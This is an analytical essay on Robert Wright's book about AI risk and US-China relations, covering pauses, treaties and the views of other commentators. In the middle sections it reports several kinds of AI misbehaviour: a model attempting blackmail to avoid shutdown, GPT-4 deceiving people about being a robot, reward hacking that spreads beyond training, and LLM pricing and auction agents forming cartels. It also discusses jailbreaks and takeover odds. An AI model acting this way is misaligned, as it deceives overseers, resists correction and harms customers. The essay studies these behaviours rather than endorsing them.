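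A hawk might answer that a stable autocracy facing a disordered democracy is all the more reason to fear China. It is also unclear how much of the speed comes from the rivalry with Beijing. If that rivalry ended, American companies would still compete with one another, although they would lose a useful argument against regulation.

Wright's example of the link between disorder and dictatorship is Germany between the world wars. The timing supports him, since the Nazis won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, when more than five million Germans were out of work. But the United States kept its elections and courts even though about a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. Britain and Sweden also remained democracies. Disorder can even bring down a dictator, as in Indonesia in 1998, when Suharto resigned after a financial crisis and riots.

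Disorder gives would-be autocrats an opportunity, but the outcome depends heavily on whether parties, judges and soldiers defend the constitution. The Weimar Republic was a young democracy that many of its elites wanted to be rid of. Wright has to show that America today is more like Weimar Germany than like the America of 1933, and saying that the country is already destabilised is only a first step towards showing that.

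AI could also make the historical record a poor guide. If it frees foreign autocrats from depending on obedient soldiers and officials, as Amodei fears, it would do the same for an American autocrat. A takeover might not be much easier to begin, but it would be far harder to reverse, and this is where Wright's political fears become fears about existential risk.

His remedy carries some of the same danger. If the government vets powerful models before companies release them, the executive branch gains control over a technology that is very useful to authoritarians, and international rules could concentrate power further. Wright calls this one of the great dilemmas of AI. He wants only as much centralisation as is needed to keep the technology under control, but has not worked out how much that is.

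### Two routes to deceptive machines

Wright also expects AI systems to deceive people and seek power, partly because such behaviour helps with almost any goal, so a capable system may work it out for itself. He resisted this argument in 2010. According to Publishers Weekly, the book's evidence includes two cases of such behaviour. Anthropic's Claude attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, and GPT-4 persuaded people online that it was not a robot so that they would solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep bots out) for it.

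The other reason is that customers will want these traits. In a line from the book that Labenz read out on The Cognitive Revolution, Wright says the evolutionary question is "not what traits are possible, but what traits get selected", and alignment researchers will not do the selecting. If an AI agent were selling his next book and no publisher had made an offer, Wright would want it to hint that he was having lunch with another publisher, rather than admit there were no offers and invite a bid of one dollar. A business that tells an agent to raise revenue through social media will likewise prefer one that notices who is powerful and wins their favour.

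Companies may not know what they are rewarding. Wright imagines AI systems carrying out long strategies that their owners don't fully understand, with the owners giving approval only after they see the results. An employer who asks no questions about a profitable employee may treat a profitable AI the same way.

Much of this falls short of misalignment in the usual sense. An agent that hides its client's weak position is doing what the client wants, and human lawyers and estate agents do the same without cheating their clients. People buying an AI agent have strong reasons to reject one that deceives *them*. Wright's argument supports the larger fears only if AIs that deceive outsiders come to deceive their owners too.

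Labenz described research at Anthropic in which models rewarded for cheating in training began to cheat more generally. The company's countermeasure, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw in the exercise is acceptable, which gives it less reason to cheat elsewhere. Labenz had also asked someone at Anthropic about Vending-Bench, a test in which an AI runs a vending machine business and sometimes fixes prices or acts ruthlessly. The person wasn't too worried, since the model could probably tell it was in a test, but he thought there would probably be a problem if developers trained models in long, competitive environments that often rewarded deception. Labenz expects economic pressure to push developers to do this, because customers will want an AI that rivals can't take advantage of.

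### The price-fixing experiments

Wright's favourite laboratory example is a study in which two language models, each running a company, fixed prices. He doesn't name it in the interviews, but his description fits two papers with similar designs. In *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (2023), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over many rounds. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more by changing its price alone, was 6, and the cartel price, which would maximise their joint profit, was 8.

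When the agents couldn't communicate, their prices repeatedly settled at around 7, halfway to the cartel price. When they could talk, they began discussing pricing within the first 20 rounds, and after 1,000 rounds their prices were very close to 8. They often told each other about planned changes, which built trust and made a price war less likely.

*Shall We Team Up* (2024) has a similar result and is closer in date to the study Wright describes. Two firms that couldn't communicate began to raise their prices after about 200 rounds, while firms that could reached the maximum profit. According to University at Buffalo (2025), the researchers deliberately left out instructions such as "you may cooperate".

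Wright told Shapira that the models had spontaneously arrived at a scheme that would violate antitrust law. But the models had been told to maximise profit, and their training text presumably contained a good deal about cartels. The experiments show that a goal and an opportunity can be enough to produce collusion, but not that AI systems have goals of their own or would side with each other against people. Wright mainly uses the study to illustrate machines' broader ability to recognise a non-zero-sum situation and cooperate in it. Here the cooperation benefited both sellers at their customers' expense.

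Later work suggests that the effect is not limited to one game. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents reached prices above the competitive level without communicating, and that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how far prices rose. The agents saw only the market's history and their own notes from earlier rounds, a set-up that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses to test remedies. Collusion without communication may be harder to police, because American antitrust law generally requires an agreement. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, bidders could message each other over eight rounds, and every model tested used the messages to form a cartel without being prompted to.

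### Yudkowsky, Hinton and Shapira on the odds

Wright now says that Yudkowsky was almost alone in foreseeing deceptive, power-seeking AI, and that laboratory studies and events have confirmed his predictions to an impressive extent. In the book, Wright gives more space to the possibility of a rogue AI than to social disruption, though the disruption worries him more in the near term. When Rozenshtein remarked on this, Wright said that readers need more persuading about a rogue AI.

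Wright still doesn't share Yudkowsky's confidence. Yudkowsky, co-author with Nate Soares of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks it close to inevitable that a superintelligence would develop goals at odds with human ones, including new goals that nobody can now imagine. Wright thinks that nobody has debunked the concern and that these scenarios are "not radically implausible".

Failing to refute an argument doesn't tell anyone how likely its conclusion is. Suppose a takeover requires four things: AI becomes far more capable than people, it acquires harmful goals, its makers fail to notice or correct them, and nobody can stop it afterwards. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, would put the odds of a takeover at about 6%, while someone who gives each step 90% would put them at about 66%. Neither Wright nor Yudkowsky has offered such a breakdown,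 but it shows how two people can accept the same reasoning and estimate very different odds.

Hinton's estimate is also higher than Wright's. According to Shapira, Hinton has mentioned 50% but lowers this to 10–20% out of respect for less worried colleagues. Before Hinton's warning in 2023, Wright had not taken seriously the idea that AI could directly cause extinction.

Shapira puts his own probability of doom at 50% by 2050. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he defines doom as the permanent loss of more than 99% of the value the future could have held. He considers other double-digit estimates reasonable, such as the 12% he remembers hearing from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. But he finds numbers such as 3% or 0.01% indefensible, because they imply too much confidence about a future nobody understands. Wright's figure for extinction falls just below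 the range Shapira considers reasonable.

Shapira told Wright that 5% was too low even for nuclear war, let alone AI. Wright answered that seven people wandering around in the rubble would not be extinction. Elsewhere, Shapira puts the chance of a nuclear war sending humanity back to the Stone Age at 1% a year, or about 63% over a century if the rate stays constant. Such a war would count towards Wright's 50% for catastrophe, which removes part of the disagreement. They still disagree about AI, because Shapira's 50% is for a permanent loss within a much shorter time.

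Shapira also questioned whether Wright's theory of history applies to machines. In biology, he argued, no single creature can take over the world, because they all get sick, need sleep and depend on others, so cooperation tends to benefit them. A non-biological replicator might have no such limits. Wright replied that small groups of people can already use technology to gain great power, and that he had never promised a good god. He still hopes for a relationship in which people and AI both gain. But by the logic of *Nonzero*, that hope is strongest while each side can do something for the other, and an AI that could maintain itself might have little to gain from people.

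## Pauses, treaties and Wright's place among commentators since June 2026

In June 2026 Shapira asked Wright whether he would speed AI up, slow it down or leave its pace alone. "Slow, slow, slow," Wright answered, though he admitted that this would be hard to arrange. He told Rozenshtein that when AI companies complain that regulation would slow them down, the right reply is that this is "a feature, not a bug".

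Wright could support a temporary pause in large training runs, the long computations that produce new models, if it were politically feasible enough not to cause turmoil of its own. The United States and China would also each need to see enough of the other's work to trust that it wasn't cheating. Otherwise, he feared, Americans would become sure that China was training models in secret, and some would demand pre-emptive strikes.

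A pause of this kind would leave existing models in use, and Wright expects change to continue "at a brisk pace" as people find new uses for them. He meant this as reassurance, but it also limits how much a pause could do about his main near-term worry. Stopping large training runs would help most against dangers that depend on future abilities, such as rogue systems and new weapons, and less against job losses and persuasive bots, which existing models can already produce. To address those, governments would also need rules on how companies deploy AI.

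Shapira asked whether Wright would accept a treaty that countries enforced with drones and, against serious violators, airstrikes. Yudkowsky had argued in a 2023 essay for *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Wright replied that such scenarios might prove "ultimately destabilizing". This is consistent with his objection to mutually assured AI malfunction, because a nuclear power that has just lost a data centre may not care whether the attacker calls the attack sabotage or law enforcement.

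Countries could impose milder penalties than airstrikes. They could cut a cheat off from chips, or declare the pause over and resume training themselves, much as a party to an arms treaty can withdraw when the other side breaks it. But these penalties deter cheating only if the other countries find out before the cheat has gained a decisive advantage. A pause enforced without airstrikes therefore needs very good monitoring, which explains why Wright cares so much about transparency.

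### A China hawk considers a treaty

In July 2026 Wright found support for a treaty from Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI and a known China hawk. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes the reasoning of Harris, who had said on his podcast that "a treaty with China is going to have to be on the table".

The Trump administration had recently kept two powerful models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6, off the market while it assessed their risks. Fable is Anthropic's Mythos with added guardrails, which make it refuse certain requests. Users often find jailbreaks, or ways around guardrails, and Harris said nobody knew how to stop these. He was certain that China would jailbreak Mythos and any similarly capable OpenAI model once the companies released them.

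So the government had good reason to hold models back, perhaps for longer than it did. But if it did this routinely, the whole American industry would lose money and time, and China could use the delay to race ahead, including in cyberweapons. Harris saw two ways to prevent that. The United States could sign a treaty that both sides could verify and enforce, or it could damage China's ability to build AI through "sub-threshold warfare", meaning hostile acts just short of open war. He thought verification would be "very hard" but still wanted the treaty considered seriously.

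Wright dislikes the second option partly because nobody can be sure of keeping such a conflict below the threshold. His case for a treaty is broader, covering every AI danger that crosses borders. He thinks the two AI superpowers are the natural ones to begin.

Harris's choice is starker than it needs to be, because a government can delay a model's release without stopping the research behind it. In August, The Innermost Loop (2026), a commentator's blog, relayed a report that Anthropic had finished training Mythos 2 and was withholding it while continuing work on Mythos 3. If companies can do this, China gains less from American caution than Harris supposed, though the companies still lose the sales that pay for the next model. The choice is much harder to avoid when training itself is dangerous, as it would be with a system that might escape its developers' control.

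Wright also hoped that other hawks would follow Harris as they learned more about the technology. One hawk coming to favor a treaty is weak evidence that others would, and Harris had not become a dove. Harris later debated how to deal with China on Wright's podcast, in a segment that Wright made public in November.

### Limited deals and organic transparency

Some hawkish safety analysts say Washington can make AI agreements with Beijing while the two remain adversaries, as it did with Moscow. Wright agrees this is possible, but thinks "surgical collaboration" won't be enough. He told Rozenshtein that monitoring AI will be harder than monitoring nuclear weapons, and that a few separate deals will probably fall short over time.

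He therefore wants deep economic, scientific and cultural engagement to supplement formal monitoring, because it would bring what he calls organic transparency. Countries on good terms learn much about each other outside formal inspections. Engineers change jobs, researchers write papers together and companies buy from each other, all of which makes a large project harder to hide.

The best argument for the limited approach is that the two governments don't need to like or trust each other. Each only has to prefer the deal to an unrestrained race and be able to catch the other cheating. Washington and Moscow limited their missiles in 1972, during the Vietnam War, and checked compliance largely with spy satellites. Reconciliation could take decades, and one crisis over Taiwan could undo it. If powerful AI is only a few years away, a treaty that depends on reconciliation may come too late.

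Engagement also has a mixed record as a source of information. The United States and China traded heavily and exchanged hundreds of thousands of students for decades, but researchers studying commercial satellite images revealed China's new fields of missile silos in 2021. Governments take most care to hide military projects from the visitors and business partners who would supply organic transparency.

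Satellites are much less useful for monitoring AI, however. They can find a large data centre but can't show what is being trained there, and people can copy a finished model in secret. The treaty banning biological weapons, also from 1972, had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret weapons programme. The West learned the programme's true size mainly from scientists who defected. This supports Wright's point that knowledge from people can fill gaps in formal monitoring. But the scientists defected from a closed and hostile country, so the case doesn't show that friendly relations would have exposed the programme sooner.

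Wright has himself suggested a limited bargain that could start the process. In NonZero's *The China Chip Rorschach Test*, he proposed that Washington relax its chip restrictions to the extent that China helps build a framework for international cooperation on AI. America would "use our leverage, while it lasts" to reach a world in which it no longer needed that leverage. This is one of his more practical ideas, but it complicates his case against export controls, because the controls have some value if Beijing would make concessions to remove them. It also suggests that the two approaches are compatible, since a narrow deal could come first and broader engagement could help it last.

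### The dilemma of control

Rozenshtein thought the book's proposals amounted to a kind of world government. Wright prefers the term "global governance", partly because it annoys fewer people, but mainly because it implies less centralisation. He wants nations to keep a continuing say in the rules, and notes that the United States and China could do much of the work without any global body.

He already worries that a president could abuse control over AI at home, and he thinks the danger is greater globally. Rival states limit what a national tyranny can do, and its people can hope for help from abroad, but a worldwide totalitarian state would have no rivals. He expects some worldwide order to emerge in any case. The Cognitive Revolution quotes a passage from the book in which he says the question is "whether you build yourself a home or stumble your way into a prison".

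The Fable episode is a small example of the difficulty. Wright thought the government was right in principle to hold the model back, but objected to the way Trump used that power. One partial answer is to separate the power to stop AI from the power to use it. Inspectors who could verify and halt a training run but never held the model would be less useful to a dictator than a state laboratory with a monopoly. The inspectors could still favour some countries or companies over others, and somebody would have to supervise them.

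### What the US-China talks produced

Trump's summit in Beijing in May 2026 led to an agreement to start official talks on AI. Wright told Shapira that the talks were narrowly framed, and that the two governments seemed mainly worried about what criminals or terrorists could do with a tool like Mythos. In July he predicted that the conversation would "naturally grow in scope" as AI advanced, provided that both sides kept it going and avoided disruptions elsewhere in the relationship, which he called "a big if".

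The agenda did grow. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that Washington announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after another summit in September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Trump and Xi Jinping then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) noted that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

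Wright's forecast has done fairly well so far, since the talks moved from hacking tools to incidents and military decisions within six months. But Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and their officials had met in Geneva that year to discuss AI. The reported results also don't include the inspections and limits on training that Wright's pause would need. An incident channel may be the most useful result, because each government could use it to ask whether a computer failure was an attack before retaliating.

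### From an international pause to a national one

Opinion in the American AI industry changed quickly in the same months. In June, Anthropic said governments and companies should be able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The company warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, might be closer than many people believed. Wright welcomed Anthropic's position as progress but pointed out that it had offered only to begin researching how a pause might work. "Surely this isn't the first time it's occurred to you," he said on The Cognitive Revolution.

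A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed, signed by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki among others. In *The intensifying slow-AI-down vibe*, on 30 July, Wright (2026) and Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, discussed whether the letter asked for too little and whether recursive self-improvement was the wrong red line. It is an awkward red line because AI already helps to write the software for its successors, and its share of the work can rise gradually without any moment when an inspector could say the line had been crossed.

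On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace (Foster, 2026, *AI leaders call for a slowdown*). By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), and the companies wanted the government to make a slowdown binding on everyone. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. *Holding up more voices in this big week* (Palfrey, 2026) called the announcements a good thing but "just words" from companies with a long record of charging ahead.

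Wright's position then became firmer. In June he had said only that he could imagine a pause he would support, and the one he described depended on transparency between countries. On 20 November he declared in "It's Time to Start Governing AI" that "a national AI pause is needed" and rejected the arguments against one. A national pause would not have to be imposed by force, since American courts and regulators can police American companies, but it would still leave the suspicion he feared in June, because Americans would wonder what China was doing while they waited.

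Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which reviews a 2023 debate about pausing, sets out two standard objections. The first is that a country pausing alone uses up its lead. If the United States is seven months ahead, as Wright wrote in April, and China keeps its present speed, a six-month pause would cut that lead to about one month. This matters less to Wright than to a hawk, because he wants neither country to dominate and thinks a large American lead could provoke an attack. He would still have to persuade voters who disagree.

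The other objection is that chips keep improving during a pause, so AI might leap ahead when training resumes, and a sudden jump may be harder to manage than steady progress. This is a serious problem for a short pause with no plan for ending it. Governments could reduce the jump by letting companies scale up only in steps, with safety tests at each one, but they would need to write those rules before the pause ended.

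### Wright and the other commentators

Four days after calling for a national pause, Wright released a long conversation with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose warning about "rogue humans" Wright had partly accepted in 2023, argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, which transformed society over decades. In their view, new methods may appear quickly, but firms, hospitals and courts take much longer to reorganise their work around them, which gives people time to adapt and keep control.

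Wright had told Shapira that he could accept the phrase if it were defined carefully enough, but that AI differs from every earlier technology in very important ways. He and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree mainly about speed. Wright expects AI to upset jobs, schools and family life all at once within several years, which is unlikely if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow. Slow adoption is most plausible where errors have serious consequences and regulators are strict. It is less plausible for chatbots and AI companions, which people can start using the day they hear of them.

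The table compares these positions. Andreessen's view of China comes from the end of "Why AI Will Save the World", where he calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all.

| Commentator | Main danger | Preferred pace | View of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Social breakdown, authoritarian rule and war; rogue AI too | Slower, with a national pause | A rival that America must learn to work with |
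| Yudkowsky | Superintelligence that kills everyone | A worldwide halt | A necessary party to the halt |
| Amodei | Misaligned AI, and autocracies that gain decisive power from AI | Slower at the frontier, by his September 2026 essay | An adversary to deny chips and outcompete |
| Andreessen | Losing AI's benefits, or losing to China | As fast as possible | The main threat |
| Elmore | Loss of control over AI | A pause now | A partner in an international treaty |
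| Narayanan and Kapoor | Misuse, accidents and unequal power | No general pause; gradual adoption | A narrow lead in models matters less than how widely a country uses AI |

People's views on how fast AI should develop don't predict their views on China. Since September, Amodei and Wright have both wanted AI to slow down, but they still disagree strongly about China. Wright told Shapira that David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom many associate with the White House's AI policy, is an accelerationist but not a China hawk.

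Wright told Rozenshtein that most of the influential people in AI safety are China hawks. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* suggests one reason. Safety researchers had proposed restricting computing hardware to control AI, while officials in Washington were looking for "choke point technologies" to use against China, and chips suited both purposes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies another influence, a 2021 government commission led by Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. The commission recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment.

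But other commentators also oppose the race. Tegmark attacked Amodei's strategy in 2024. Tristan Harris, Barcay and Raskin devoted a podcast, *The AI ‘Race’*, to the "What about China?" argument, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* discusses whether "race" is the right word. The preferred plan in *AI 2040*, a widely discussed scenario, is a deal between the US and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, though Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* calls the scenario's economics absurd.

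Yudkowsky's institute also wants an international agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several futures, including a light-touch world like today's, one where countries sabotage each other's projects, and one where the world builds an "off switch" and halts dangerous work. It concludes that only the last avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The institute wants cooperation with China because it fears superintelligence, whereas Wright would want that cooperation even if superintelligence never came. His belief that a lasting agreement requires a general improvement in relations is more unusual.

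### The reception of *The God Test*

Publishers Weekly called the book "intriguing but unconvincing" in April 2026. Its reviewer praised the accessible overview of AI but found Wright's remedies (cognitive empathy, resistance to tribalism and a true global community) "overly simplistic". The reviewer also warned that readers who wanted concrete solutions would be disappointed.

Podcast hosts were kinder to the book, but hosts tend to be polite to their guests, so their doubts deserve more attention than their praise. Shapira found few surprises in it for people who follow AI closely, but ranked it as one of the three best books for newcomers. Labenz admired its synthesis of AI research but conceded that some listeners might think Wright a dreamer. Rozenshtein, a law professor who now works at Anthropic, called it excellent but hadn't expected a book about AI and geopolitics to end with a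 case for mindfulness. "I want it to work," he said, "but I worry."

William Benzon is sympathetic to Wright's diagnosis. In *Trump's accidental triumph in Beijing* (2026), a post on his blog New Savanna, he reproduced most of Wright's newsletter on the May summit and said he shared the public anxiety about AI that Wright documented there. He sees that anxiety as a sign that institutions have failed while engineering has succeeded.

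Wright defends the book's ending by arguing that biased thinking keeps governments from making deals that would benefit them. As an example, he told Rozenshtein that Nicholas Burns, a former US ambassador to China, had criticised Trump for not confronting Beijing about bullying its neighbours at sea. Wright thought the Chinese would have laughed at such a lecture from a country that had just invaded Venezuela and bombed Iran. He then imagined a Martian deciding which country should not dominate AI. The Martian might notice that China had not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States had done so, on average, at least once under each president.

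The exercise exposes an assumption that many Americans never examine, but Wright's version makes China look a little more peaceful than it has been. Chinese forces killed dozens of Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in 1988 and fought Indian troops on the Himalayan border in 2020.

Publishers Weekly's complaint is fair about the book's broadest advice, but less fair about Wright's work as a whole. Outside the book he has proposed a bargain over chips and a national pause, both of which a government could adopt. He still lacks a detailed answer to Rozenshtein, who told him that even hawks would like to cooperate with China if they could, so the problem is to design institutions under which neither side can take advantage of the other. Wright answered mostly by describing the change in outlook that people would need. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev limited their missiles in 1972 without much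 change in outlook, because each could count the other's launchers and neither could afford an endless race.
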